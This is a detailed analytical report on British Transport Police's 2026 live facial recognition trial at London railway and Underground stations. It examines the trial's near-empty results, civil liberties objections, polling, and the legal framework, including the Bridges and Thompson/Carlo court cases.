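In Western Australia, a police trial in 2026 led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 scans. At the same rate of arrests per scan, BTP would have made about 44 arrests. This comparison is looser than the one with Croydon because a state police force deals with every kind of crime and can draw on far more suspects than a railway force, and because a count of scans may include the same person many times. The rate of incorrect alerts, about 1 in 153,000 scans, is somewhat higher than BTP's, but BTP had only one false alert, which is too few to show a real difference.

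### Why did the cameras find nobody?

BTP told Jaffer that it had set "a deliberately high threshold" to make misidentification less likely. BTP was evidently referring to the similarity score, although Jaffer's article takes this to mean that it was looking only for serious offenders. The threshold explains very little. The Met's record shows the same setting, 0.64, for its January deployments, which produced 33 alerts, none of them false, from about 61,000 faces.

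#### A short list

A shorter watchlist should produce fewer correct alerts. At the Met's January rate, scanning 500,000 faces would produce about 270. If BTP's watchlists had 2,000 names, about an eighth as many as the Met's, the expected number would fall to 32. With 500 names, it would be eight, and the chance of getting no correct alerts would still be only about 1 in 3,000.

The length of the list therefore cannot fully explain the empty result, unless BTP's lists were much shorter than it says they typically are. The calculation assumes that people on BTP's list were as likely to be scanned as people on the Met's list. The result suggests they were less likely.

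#### The wrong place or the wrong time

It could plausibly be wrong because a London terminus draws commuters from much of southern England and tourists from everywhere, so any one suspect from Croydon or Camden is a tiny part of the crowd. A high street draws many of the same local people week after week. Rush hour makes this worse because it adds thousands of commuters without necessarily adding anyone BTP wants.

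Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, said police have to get the place, the time of day and the make-up of the watchlist right together, and the people on the list have to be likely to turn up. His comments appeared in the Russian newspaper Российская газета's report on the trial, *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026).

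The result can be turned into a rough test of how likely they were to turn up. Suppose the lists averaged 2,000 people and the software recognised 79% of those who walked past, as it did in Mansfield's test at this threshold. Over 18 deployments there were 36,000 chances for a listed person to appear. Getting no alerts suggests, at 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about four such passes:

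$$\frac{3}{0.79} \approx 3.8 \qquad\qquad \frac{3.8}{36{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}500}$$

On these assumptions, the average person on the list had less than a 1 in 9,000 chance of walking past the cameras on a given day. That falls well short of the "realistic prospects" in BTP's policy.

British Transport Police (BTP) could learn more by comparing the hours and stations it chose with the times and places of its past arrests. Outsiders could help if BTP published each deployment's start and finish times, as Greater Manchester Police does. The results BTP has promised to publish include the date and duration but not the time of day.

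#### Missed matches

The software might have missed wanted people who did walk past. At a recognition rate of 79%, it would miss two in a row only about 4% of the time. Custody images are often old and concourses are crowded, so the real rate may well have been lower. But even at 30%, the chance of missing ten in a row would be under 3%. Ordinary misses could therefore account for a handful of undetected people, but only a serious fault, such as badly adjusted cameras, could account for the dozens expected from the comparison with the Met.

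The tests with volunteers should reveal such a fault. If ten volunteers walked past twice at each of the 18 deployments, BTP would have 360 passes, enough to measure a recognition rate of 79% to within about four percentage points. A result near 79% would make missed matches an unlikely explanation, while 20% would mean the trial provided very little evidence about whether wanted people use these stations.

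Under the policy, the recognition rate should be "recorded and reported", but it is not among the results that BTP must publish after each deployment, even though it is probably the most useful number for understanding an empty result. The policy is also inconsistent about where the tests take place. In one passage, volunteers walk through the zone at the start of a deployment, and in another they do so at a police site away from the public. A test at a police site would check the equipment but would not show how low ceilings or crowds at Liverpool Street affect recognition. Even a test on the concourse should be repeated when the station is busy.

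#### Wanted people staying away

Some wanted people probably use the notices to avoid the cameras, as any passenger can. But the Met also puts up signs and still finds wanted people with its cameras, so avoidance would have to be far more common in stations to explain the whole gap.

This explanation is also the hardest to test. BTP could count the people who turn back or take the other route. If only 20 did so in a day, they could not include many wanted people. But the count would miss anyone who had read the announcement and travelled from a different station. Searching for people on the list with cameras at other stations would find some of them, but it would mean scanning more passengers.

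Of these explanations, the combination of location and watchlist fits the evidence best. BTP was looking for relatively few people in crowds where they were unlikely to be. That judgement could change with the lengths of the watchlists and the results of the volunteer tests, both of which BTP should have.

### Why did BTP carry on?

BTP did not say that the results had led to the extension. It told Jaffer that the pilot was meant to assess LFR in a railway environment, "which presents a unique set of operational challenges". In Transport for London's announcement, Chief Superintendent Casey spoke of "continuing to refine how it is used across the railway network".

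A pilot can reasonably continue after a disappointing start if something changes. BTP moved the trial to the Underground but kept much the same watchlist. It did not add people wanted by other forces, even though officers had arrested four such people during the deployments. Changing only the location would make the experiment cleaner, but it is also harder to get a good picture of each face on the Underground. If the cameras again found nobody, BTP would not know whether wanted people were absent or the software had missed them, unless it had good results from testing the software on volunteers in the same stations.

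More scanning would add only a little precision. At the same pace, four more months would add about 12 deployments and 330,000 faces. If those also produced no correct alerts, the upper limit on the rate of correct alerts would fall from 6 to about 3.6 per million faces.

Sampson said of the first phase, "Success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught," and added that in this respect the trial did not "appear to have been very fruitful". McKay notes that Sampson now works for Facewatch, a company that runs LFR in shops. Sampson therefore has a commercial interest in the technology's reputation, and perhaps in the contrast between the trial and shops, where Sampson says the technology works well, but the criticism rests on BTP's own figures.

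BTP can learn from the results before its final assessment. Its policy requires a debrief within 31 days of every deployment, and regular public meetings at which the British Transport Police Authority, which oversees the force, reviews LFR's performance. If BTP did the debriefs properly, it should have known well before August that it needed to explain an empty result.

### Did the cameras deter anyone or make passengers feel safer?

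Sampson pointed out that success in a shop means that the unwanted people don't come in. The same could be true of a station, where the absence of alerts would be partly good news if robbers stayed away because of the cameras. BTP's trial has not shown that LFR deters anyone on the railway, although Transport for London claims that its use by the Met and other forces is "proven to deter and find wanted criminals".

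BTP's policy commits it to monitoring recorded crime in LFR zones by type, along with arrests, charges and repeat offenders found through alerts. By the end of July, alerts had led to no arrests or charges and had identified no repeat offenders. BTP reported that crime fell during the deployments, but its statement to Jaffer gave no figure for the fall.

Crime figures would be hard to interpret even without the extra officers who came with the cameras. Suppose, for illustration, that a large station normally records two crimes during a deployment of five and a half hours. BTP would then expect 36 over 18 deployments, but random variation could bring that down to 27, a fall of 25%. Some offenders might also go to the next station or come back the next day, so BTP would need to check crime at those places and times too.

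BTP gauges the public's response partly from comments that people submit through QR codes and other channels. After each deployment, staff sort these into positive, neutral and negative. The comments can reveal specific problems, such as a poorly placed sign, but people who scan a code on a police poster are unlikely to be typical passengers.

TfL plans to research how safe people feel at the start and end of the programme, as part of a wider evaluation. This should provide better evidence, though people can feel safer without being safer. The 2024 research on women and girls gives TfL a reason to try LFR, but that research predates the trial by almost two years, so it cannot show what the trial achieved.

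A survey that compares August with November will also have to account for the season, because many people travel home from work in the dark in November, which could make them feel less safe whatever BTP does. Passengers who feel safer might be responding to the extra officers, or might wrongly believe that the cameras have been catching people. TfL could allow for the season by asking the same questions at similar stations without LFR, and for the officers by including some stations that had extra patrols but no cameras.

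## Does the trial treat passengers like suspects?

British Transport Police (BTP) compares passengers' faces with a watchlist, and nearly all of those faces belong to people it has no reason to suspect. Campaigners say this treats the public like suspects. That is close to literally true of anyone whom officers stop after a false alert, but it exaggerates what happens to everyone else, because BTP never learns their names. BTP still checks them, though, and the usual replies to the campaigners do not change that fact.

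### Who made the charge?

The charge comes from Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, who described LFR in a statement dated 12 August 2026 as technology that "treats the public like suspects and turns us into walking ID cards". Journalists evidently had the statement before 12 August, because TechRadar's *London Underground is trialing live face scanning from today* quoted it on the day of the Victoria deployment. TechRadar's headline attributed the charge to "privacy groups", but Carlo is the only campaigner in the article.

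Carlo also predicted that the expansion would "capture millions of innocent people's faces". At the pace of the first six months, BTP would need about two years to capture two million faces.

Other campaigners have said similar things, mostly about other operations. Also on 12 August, Ruth Ehrlich of the human rights group Liberty (2026) objected to permanent cameras on Oxford Street scanning everyone "regardless of whether they are suspected of any wrongdoing". On 23 June, Jack Coulson of Big Brother Watch (2026) called the Met's fixed cameras a "digital police line-up". In the group's first statement on the station trial, on 12 February, Matthew Feeney called it disproportionate to subject "law-abiding passengers to mass biometric surveillance" (Big Brother Watch, 2026).

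### From a scan to a suspect

Put together, the campaigners' statements suggest this argument:

1. Comparing a face with a police list is an identity check.
2. The police should check people's identity only if they have some ground for suspicion.
3. The cameras check everyone who walks through the zone.
4. So BTP treats everyone who walks through the zone as a suspect.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that doing to people what the police should do only to suspects amounts to treating them like suspects. Someone could reasonably deny this. Airport staff screen every passenger's bag, but few travellers feel accused, because nobody has singled them out.

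#### Is it an identity check?

The system does not identify people who are not on the watchlist. If a woman walks past the cameras without raising an alert, BTP finds out only that she did not look enough like anyone it was seeking, whereas an officer who asks her name finds out who she is. This counts against Coulson's description of the scans as "intrusive biometric identity checks" in Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026). It also makes Carlo's "walking ID cards" too strong, since an ID card names everyone who carries one.

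An officer who runs a name through police records often only wants to know whether the police are looking for that person. Officers can find this out with live facial recognition without knowing the name. How much the software reveals also depends on whose photographs are on the watchlist. If a police force loaded every passport photograph in the country, the same software could identify most passengers. Only the British Transport Police's watchlist rules prevent this.

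#### Do the police need a ground for suspicion?

The Green Assembly member Zoë Garbett said in a London Assembly release about the Met's cameras that "you shouldn't be monitored unless there's a suspicion of wrongdoing". This principle is very broad, and would also rule out ordinary CCTV and perhaps a constable watching a concourse. Coulson's principle in the June statement, that people who have done nothing wrong should not have to identify themselves to the police, is narrower and more convincing. British practice is already close to it, since an officer can ask anyone for a name, but a person under no suspicion can usually decline to give it. A passenger in front of the cameras can't decline in the same way.

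Police officers reply that they have always looked for wanted people in crowds. The Law Gazette reported that when the Met first introduced LFR, assistant commissioner Nick Ephgrave told reporters that officers already received daily briefings on suspects to look out for, and that LFR made this tactic more effective. This is a good reply as far as it goes, because people don't normally think that an officer with a robber's photograph in mind is treating everyone on the concourse as a robber.

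British Transport Police justifies LFR partly by how much more it can do than an officer. Its equality assessment says that an officer "cannot possibly remember all the faces" on a watchlist. Checking half a million passengers against a list of 2,000 takes about a billion comparisons. Because officers' memory and attention are limited, most people used to walk through a station unchecked. LFR removes that limit, so people's acceptance of officers looking for wanted faces does not settle whether they should accept LFR.

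BTP also argues in the same assessment that LFR could reduce stops and searches of law-abiding people. If officers can find a robber by face, they may not need to stop several men who fit a vague description. Someone who dislikes suspicionless checks might well prefer a scan to those stops. But BTP gives no evidence for the effect, and LFR can't replace a search for a knife. BTP could test this by comparing its stop-and-search records on days with and without the cameras.

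#### Does deletion make a difference?

The cameras check almost everyone in the station, but they miss passengers who take the other route or never show the camera a usable face. Supporters defend scanning the rest by pointing to deletion. Anya Proops KC, representing the Met in the High Court, called the intrusion "only minimal" because the system deletes non-matches "a fraction of a second" after capture, City AM reported.

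Deleting the templates protects passengers by preventing BTP from using them later to work out where someone has been. That addresses the fear of a police record, but not the objection to the check itself. An officer who reads someone's driving licence and hands it straight back has still checked it. BTP also keeps the ordinary video for up to 31 days.

#### What if only an alert leads to contact?

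LFR prompts officers to approach a passenger only when it produces an alert, and it produced one alert in the first six months. Almost everyone BTP scanned therefore went on their way without speaking to an officer. This is the best reason to think that "like suspects" wrongly describes most passengers' experience.

It does not help people the software misidentifies. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told Jaffer that people "falsely flagged by a machine" are then questioned and "forced to prove their innocence". Passengers can normally refuse to answer, but in practice the quickest way to end such a stop is to prove who they are. The Met's system matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The police held Thompson for about 30 minutes, City AM reports, and during that time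 he was a suspect in every ordinary sense.

BTP is making a very slight check on a very large number of people without suspecting them of anything. Such a check is easier to accept if it finds dangerous offenders, but the first half million scans found nobody.

### Could the cameras change how people behave?

Another objection is that people who know about the cameras may stop doing things they have a right to do. In its August equality assessment, British Transport Police lists this "chilling" effect among the negative impacts of LFR on the public, and gives attending places of education, worship or protest as examples of what people might avoid. The force writes that LFR "has been described as" having this effect, but does not say that it agrees.

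BTP's main answer is that it uses the cameras only inside stations and not directly outside schools or places of worship, though it accepts that people travel to these places by train. If a station commander or an outside group warns that a deployment would have an unjustifiable effect on them, BTP's commanders will review the deployment and "may postpone" it. Later in the assessment, BTP lists "prohibitions" on such locations among its safeguards, but a promise to review and perhaps postpone is much weaker than a prohibition.

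The rule on protests also has an exception. BTP's policy "does not support" a planned deployment during a planned protest, unless people wanted by the police or courts raise significant public safety concerns. If a protest breaks out where the cameras are already running, the Bronze commander decides whether to continue. It is unclear how near a protest has to be for the rule to apply. BTP doesn't say, for example, whether it would cover Victoria during a march in Westminster, a mile or so away, though people travelling to the march could easily pass through the station.

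In the same document, BTP says one benefit of LFR is that it could be a "pre-planned resource for large public gatherings" and deter disorder there. BTP may be thinking of football crowds, but the phrase also covers marches, and someone deciding whether to go on one could take it as a reason to stay at home. BTP could fix this by saying that the benefit does not apply to protests.

The assessment also describes an effect that has received less attention. Some autistic people may suppress repetitive movements that help them cope, because they fear that a camera will flag them. LFR compares faces and doesn't analyse such movements, so BTP could relieve some of this fear by saying so on the poster. BTP's list of safeguards for neurodivergent passengers doesn't include such a statement.

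BTP also records a concern that people who abuse partners or relatives from immigrant communities could use the cameras to frighten them about their immigration status. It doesn't respond to this concern, which is strange given that TfL supports the trial in order to protect women. If the cameras do not check immigration status, BTP should say so on the leaflets.

Nobody has measured how many passengers have changed their behaviour. BTP worries that people avoiding the cameras could reduce the takings of station shops, and that the station's owner might have to compensate the shops. Those takings would be a rough measure of avoidance. TfL could measure it better by comparing the number of people passing through the ticket barriers on announced deployment days with the number on similar days at the same station. A small fall would be hard to detect, and neither measure would pick up passengers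 who still travel but feel watched.

### Where might it spread?

Coulson's July statement described facial recognition in London as growing "inch by inch". BTP has extended its use to the Underground, and the Met plans more fixed cameras. By 20 November, 100 Met officers were trialling handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* reported that thirteen forces in England and Wales were using or trialling LFR by May, and that the government had announced 40 more vans.

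BTP isn't responsible for most of this, and an expansion by the Met doesn't show that BTP will expand too. Predicting that one step will lead to another requires an explanation of how, and there is one here. BTP writes its own watchlist criteria within the general law, so it can widen them by revising a policy document. Once it has the cameras and trained staff, adding another category of people costs very little.

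Some possible additions to the watchlist would be popular, such as the missing people BTP hopes to include one day. Finding a missing child is much easier to defend than finding a shoplifter. But adding missing people would also lengthen the list and give BTP another reason to keep the cameras.

Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argued that police mainly use LFR to arrest people for theft rather than violent crime. If so, the Met's practice has already moved away from the cases its officers like to cite. Benali Hamdache, another Green member of the Assembly, warned in Jaffer's article of a "dangerous precedent" and said that police use LFR "without any safeguards in place". The second claim is wrong about BTP, which has written safeguards on authorisation, deletion and the threshold. A fairer complaint is that BTP can change many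 of them itself.

BTP has also tightened its rules by barring children under 13 from the watchlist for the rest of the pilot. But there is no outside check on the changes. BTP told a TfL taskforce in June that all monitoring during the pilot was internal, and that it would consider the recommendations of the London policing ethics panel if it adopted LFR fully. That scrutiny would be more useful before BTP decides whether to adopt LFR fully.

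Connecting the software to the thousands of cameras already in stations would matter more than any other change. One of BTP's advisory groups brought up camera networking in November 2025, and BTP replied that its system stands alone. If the cameras were connected, a passenger could no longer avoid the scan by walking round a yellow mast, and the police might be able to follow one person from station to station.

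### Passengers have to travel

Coulson said of the West End cameras, "To see a play, you must now pay with your privacy." A station is a worse place than a theatre district for a check that is supposed to be avoidable. A theatregoer can choose another evening, but a nurse with a shift at seven has to get to work, and the Tube may be the only practical way.

BTP responds that it will not place a facial recognition zone where it restricts access to trains or exits. Passengers can then travel without being scanned, provided there is a usable way round. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they still have to make a detour to avoid a check that the police have no particular reason to make on them.

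The burden on passengers depends on how often the cameras scan them. BTP ran 18 deployments in six months. If it had divided them equally among six stations, each station would have had one about every two months, and a commuter who travelled at other hours would have missed them, so the burden is currently small. A permanent camera at the same station could scan her twice a day, or more than 400 times in a working year, which would be much harder to justify.

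The supporters' strongest argument is also about freedom to travel. They say that a woman who avoids the Tube because she is afraid of being groped has lost more of that freedom than a woman who takes a detour to avoid a camera.

### The safety case for women and girls

Siwan Hayward of Transport for London said in its announcement that everyone should be able to travel "without fear of harassment, intimidation or violence". Hayward argued that LFR could help the police quickly find people wanted for sexual and other serious offences, and so prevent incidents. The deputy mayor, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, said that LFR was already helping the Met "get wanted criminals off the streets", and hoped that it could also help Londoners and visitors be and feel safer on public transport.

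One case shows what they have in mind. At a Met street operation in Victoria in May, the force's LFR lead, Lindsey Chiswick, described a convicted paedophile whom the system had picked out as he walked hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. He went back to prison, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). An officer who did not know his face would have seen nothing wrong. BTP's watchlist can include people under similar restrictions, so in principle its cameras could find such a man at a station.

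2CV's research for TfL, involving more than 3,000 women, girls and parents in London, shows why TfL wants to try live facial recognition.

| What they told 2CV | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 13 to 16 who had experienced unwanted sexual behaviour on a journey involving public transport in the past year | 116 of 150 | 77% |
| Girls aged 13 to 16 who had seen it happen to someone else | 136 of 150 | 91% |
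| Respondents who had chosen not to make a journey by public transport because they felt unsafe | 400 of 1,006 | 40% |

The group of 150 girls is small. If 2CV chose them at random, the 77% could be about seven points too high or too low, but even 70% would be appalling.

These figures measure harassment and fear, not whether facial recognition reduces either. TfL says that women and girls raised LFR as something that would help, but doesn't say how many out of 3,000 did, or whether the interviewer brought it up first.

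LFR also can't find a man until someone has reported him and the police have worked out who he is. If passengers report 100 out of every 1,000 incidents and the police identify a suspect in 20 of those (invented figures), the cameras could help with at most 20 of the 1,000. If those 20 men are persistent offenders, catching them could prevent many more than 20 incidents, which is a serious argument for trying LFR. TfL's work on making harassment easier to report would also help by giving BTP more names to look for.

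Supporters also cite results from street deployments. Sir Mark Rowley said the Met's Croydon pilot brought "a significant fall in violence against women and girls", according to Newswav's *Facial recognition cameras heading to London’s West End*. But the Met had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared, so outsiders could not check how it had separated the cameras' effect from other factors in Croydon.

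Women can also feel safer without facial recognition. The BBC's *Women feel safer with CCTV at bus stops, says TfL* reported that after TfL put ordinary CCTV in some bus shelters, 80% of 1,000 women surveyed said it made them feel safe, and 73% said they would be more likely to take the bus. If passengers say the same about the yellow mast, they may be responding to the sight of a camera and police officers, and the face matching may have added nothing.

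The Mayor's office has offered an assurance to people worried about LFR. A spokesperson told Jaffer that the Mayor wanted the police to be open about where, when, why and how they use it in London, and that his Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) would continue to scrutinise it. This assurance is more relevant to the Met, which MOPAC oversees, than to BTP, which answers to a separate authority. The London Assembly's *Mayor should gauge London Boroughs’ support for Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a statement of 2 July, also backs LFR if police use it lawfully and transparently, but it too is about the Met.

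### What do Londoners think?

Most Londoners support police use of facial recognition when pollsters ask about catching criminals, but many of them also worry about mistakes and want a say in the rules. Campaigners and the police have each quoted only the findings that support their own position.

The largest survey, MOPAC's *PAS_Live Facial Recognition_Q2 25-26* (2026), covers 19,200 Londoners. Ethical Marketing News' *Britons want a say on facial recognition* reports an Opinium poll of 2,000 UK adults for Face Int, which sells facial verification. Jaffer gives the answers from London. Public First's *Polling Headlines* (2026) covers a poll for the Police Foundation, a think tank. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* covers a poll conducted with the Daily Mail.

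| Pollster | People asked | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPAC, year to June 2026 | Londoners | Using LFR to identify violent criminals | 77% support |
| Opinium, 2026 | Londoners in a UK poll | Police use of facial recognition | 70% support |
| Opinium, 2026 | Londoners in a UK poll | Whether the public should have a say in its use | 72% agree |
| Public First, June 2026 | Over 1,000 Londoners | Police use of AI "generally" | 33% support, 40% oppose |
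| Ipsos, 2026 | Britons | 40 new vans to scan faces and "identify wanted criminals" | 64% support, 17% oppose |

#### The effect of the question

Hardly anyone opposes identifying violent criminals, so a question that mentions them encourages people to say yes. A question about scanning every passenger's face to look for a few hundred suspects would describe the same cameras but would probably get less support. Public First found a large effect of this kind when it asked Londoners about police use of AI. Only a third supported it in general, but at least 60% supported almost every specific use that Public First described.

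Rowley said in June that "around 80% of Londoners support its use". That is close to MOPAC's figures, but MOPAC asked about violent criminals, so its figures don't show that 80% support any use the police choose, such as looking for graffiti suspects at a Tube station.

The police can also lead people towards an answer. Computer Weekly reported that a Met officer messaged residents about the benefits of a proposed LFR operation, citing a domestic violence suspect caught with the technology elsewhere, and then asked whether they thought the operation was a good idea. The officer mentioned no drawbacks, so the Met would learn very little from the replies about what residents think after hearing both sides.

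Campaigners have also overstated the evidence. Chaggar said in response to the Opinium poll that the "vast majority of people oppose being treated like guinea pigs". In the poll, 72% of Londoners wanted a say, which is different, and 70% supported police use of the technology. More than half wanted the police to use it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Two-thirds worried about errors getting people into trouble unfairly, and half saw a risk of racial bias.

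Across the UK, 57% of people told Opinium that facial recognition was a step towards a surveillance state, and 54% said that people who have committed no crime should not worry about it, according to the GB News story reposted by longform.social. The figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% must have agreed with both statements.

#### The effect of who answers

London has about 13% of the UK's population, so unless Opinium interviewed extra Londoners, its London results come from roughly 260 people. The 70% could then easily be five or six points out. MOPAC's survey is much larger, so its most striking result, a fall in support from 84% to 77% in a year, is unlikely to be due to chance. The survey does not show why support fell, but the fall can't have been a reaction to the Underground trial, which had not begun.

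Support also varies between groups. In an earlier wave of the same survey, from 2022–23, 80% of Londoners supported using LFR to identify serious criminals. Support was five points lower among Black Londoners, eight points lower among people of mixed ethnicity and seven points higher among Asian Londoners, according to MOPAC. Views on police use of AI in general also differ by age. Public First found that 52% of Londoners aged 18 to 24 opposed it. TechRadar described the online reaction to the Underground trial as mostly negative, but online comments are not a reliable measure of what passengers as a whole think.

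The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) reports that LFR caused more debate than any other technology in focus groups with 36 Londoners. Support often depended on signs, safeguards, and who would keep the data and for how long. The Foundation concluded that the public "overall" supports LFR, but Public First's published headlines contain no question about it. The Foundation released the research to support a speech by Rowley, so it had some interest in a positive reading.

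None of these results comes from asking passengers about cameras in Tube stations. The focus groups asked the police to "prove it is useful", and people might answer a poll very differently if the pollster first told them about BTP's half a million scans without a match.

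## Is the trial lawful, and what rules are coming?

The trial is probably lawful, but no court has examined it. No Act of Parliament dealt specifically with police use of live facial recognition (LFR) when British Transport Police (BTP) switched on its cameras in February 2026, and there was still none in early December. BTP relies on general laws, court rulings about two other police forces and a policy it wrote itself. The government has promised a dedicated law, but it will come too late to govern this trial.

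### The laws that already apply

Kent Police describes the law on LFR as a "tapestry" of legislation and policy. The basic power to use the cameras comes from judge-made common law. The courts accept that constables' duty to prevent and detect crime allows them to watch people in public and to take and keep photographs for police purposes. BTP's officers have a constable's powers on the railways under the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets the police use custody images to prevent and detect crime, which covers most of the watchlist.

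Other laws limit that power. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a police force to breach the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life. To fight crime, a force may interfere with this right, but only "in accordance with the law" and only as far as is proportionate. To meet the first condition, the force needs both a legal power and published rules that are clear enough for people to foresee roughly when it will use the cameras, and tight enough to stop officers acting arbitrarily. Articles 10 and 11, on freedom of expression and assembly, set similar conditions, which matter most near a protest.

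Under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a face template is sensitive data. Without consent, the police can process it only if this is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement and meets at least one condition listed in the Act. British Transport Police (BTP) names four: its statutory purposes, the administration of justice, someone's vital interests, and the safeguarding of children and people at risk. The first two fit a search for a wanted robber well. BTP's policy document for such data lists its last update as 31 January 2025, more than a year before the trial, though the year may be a mistake for 2026.

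The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. A police force must therefore find out how its technology might affect different groups and take the findings seriously, though the duty does not guarantee equal results.

British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* lists the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act among the laws that guide the pilot. This is puzzling because the Act governs covert surveillance. The force's *LFR Policy* (2026) expressly excludes any facial recognition authorised under the Act.

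### The South Wales case

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, objected to South Wales Police scanning crowds on a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arms fair in March 2018, where he was protesting. The police were not looking for him on either occasion. They used an earlier version of NeoFace, the software BTP now uses. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five points on 11 August 2020.

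One problem was the lack of clear rules. South Wales Police could list people it wanted to arrest and anyone else it wanted intelligence about, and its documents did not properly specify where it could put the cameras. The court held that this left too much discretion to individual officers. The force's data protection assessment was unlawful for a related reason. The force had proceeded as if the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy, so it had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to deal with them.

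Bridges also won on the equality duty, because the force had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. NEC, which made the software, refused for commercial reasons to disclose its training data. The judges found this understandable, but said it did not relieve the force of its duty. The force argued that an officer always checked an alert before anyone acted on it. The judges did not think this was enough, partly because people make mistakes about identity too. They made no finding that the software was biased.

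The court did not find LFR unlawful in itself. The High Court had accepted that the common law gave the police the power to use it, and Bridges did not appeal on that point. The Court of Appeal also rejected his argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, because their potential benefits were great and their effect on him was minor. His lawyers wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that a slight effect on one person does not become weightier because many others experience it too. That reasoning is a real obstacle for anyone who wants to challenge BTP for scanning half a million people.

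### How BTP's documents respond

BTP says its Legal Mandate covers the changes that followed Bridges, and it intends to review the mandate at least once a year. BTP's documents address each fault the court found, but they address some faults better than others.

| Fault in South Wales | BTP's answer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officers had too much choice over whom to list | Written categories of people and offences | BTP's documents disagree about how likely a person must be to turn up |
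| Officers had too much choice over where to put cameras | Written grounds for each deployment, with a superintendent's authority | The same superintendent can authorise a deployment and command it |
| The data protection assessment did not deal properly with privacy | A two-stage assessment that scores the risks to passengers | No public version covers the Underground |
| The force had not looked into bias | Equality assessments and a threshold of 0.64 | Mansfield's test gives no recognition rates by ethnicity at that threshold |

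British Transport Police (BTP) most needs outside evidence for the last row. In February, it relied heavily on the officer who looks at each alert to deal with possible racial bias. That is a useful safeguard, but South Wales Police had made much the same argument and lost. BTP also cited 2018 research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found the worst performance for Black women. They tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, which is a different task from matching two faces, and they did not test NeoFace. Citing their work shows that BTP knew about the general problem, but only Mansfield's test comes close to showing that BTP's own software is acceptable.

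BTP also promised to look for trends in false alerts after each deployment. A single false alert in six months is too few to show a trend, so BTP cannot yet use this check to assess bias.

### Thompson and Carlo against the Met

The next big legal challenge began near London Bridge, where BTP would start its own trial two years later. On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) was using LFR in the area when its system mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that supports young people affected by violence. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

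Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* adds that Thompson had shown the officers several identity documents and that they repeatedly demanded fingerprint scans. Software could plausibly confuse two brothers, but it is less clear why the documents did not settle the matter. Thompson told the court that the stop left him distressed, angry and afraid that it would happen again. He has called the technology "stop and search on steroids", a phrase that Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* repeats.

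Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch joined him in bringing a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted within its legal powers. The High Court was due to hear the case in January 2026. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, intervened.

Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy left officers too much choice about where, why and against whom to use LFR, so it lacked the clarity Article 8 requires. They made the same argument under Articles 10 and 11. In their view, the Met could in practice put its cameras across large parts of London, especially in crowded places. They did not argue that LFR was unlawful in principle, that the police lacked the power to use it, or that the policy was disproportionate.

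Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The Met's policy allows LFR in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests a sought person is likely to be present. It also has rules on who can go on the watchlist, and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for every deployment. The judges held that these constraints together prevented arbitrary decisions. They found the policy materially different from the one in Bridges, and did not accept that LFR had become much more intrusive since then.

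Much of the argument concerned a phrase in the policy that lets the Met use "operational experience" to identify a crime hotspot, which the claimants said was too subjective. The judges read it as the organisation's experience, used alongside crime data and intelligence, and called the resulting system "a far cry" from one officer's hunch. They also rejected the point about crowded places, because the number of passers-by is not a criterion in the policy. Many busy places do not qualify as hotspots, although some quiet ones do.

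On protest, the judges accepted that LFR could affect freedom of expression and assembly. They gave weight to the requirement that the Met's decision-makers consider any "chilling" effect before each deployment, and to their power to refuse or change the plan.

The court held that Carlo had taken on the role of an advocate, and excluded or disregarded much of her statement as opinion. It also refused to admit the claimants' reports from a professor on the geographical reach and effectiveness of LFR, because neither bore on whether the policy was clear enough.

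Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the judgment leaves much undecided. The claimants brought no challenge under the equality duty, and the judges were not persuaded by the discrimination concerns as presented. The ruling also covers only the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, almost seven months after officers stopped Thompson, so it should not be read as approval of how they treated him.

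Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026) reported that both claimants planned to appeal. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo said the appeal would seek to reserve LFR for "the most serious cases". No Court of Appeal decision had surfaced by early December, not even on whether it would hear the case.

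### What the ruling means for BTP

BTP had promised to monitor the case for any "implications, impacts, or learning points", but it does not appear to have published any. It took a risk by launching its trial before the judgment, because a defeat for the Met would have cast doubt on BTP's similar policy within ten weeks of the launch.

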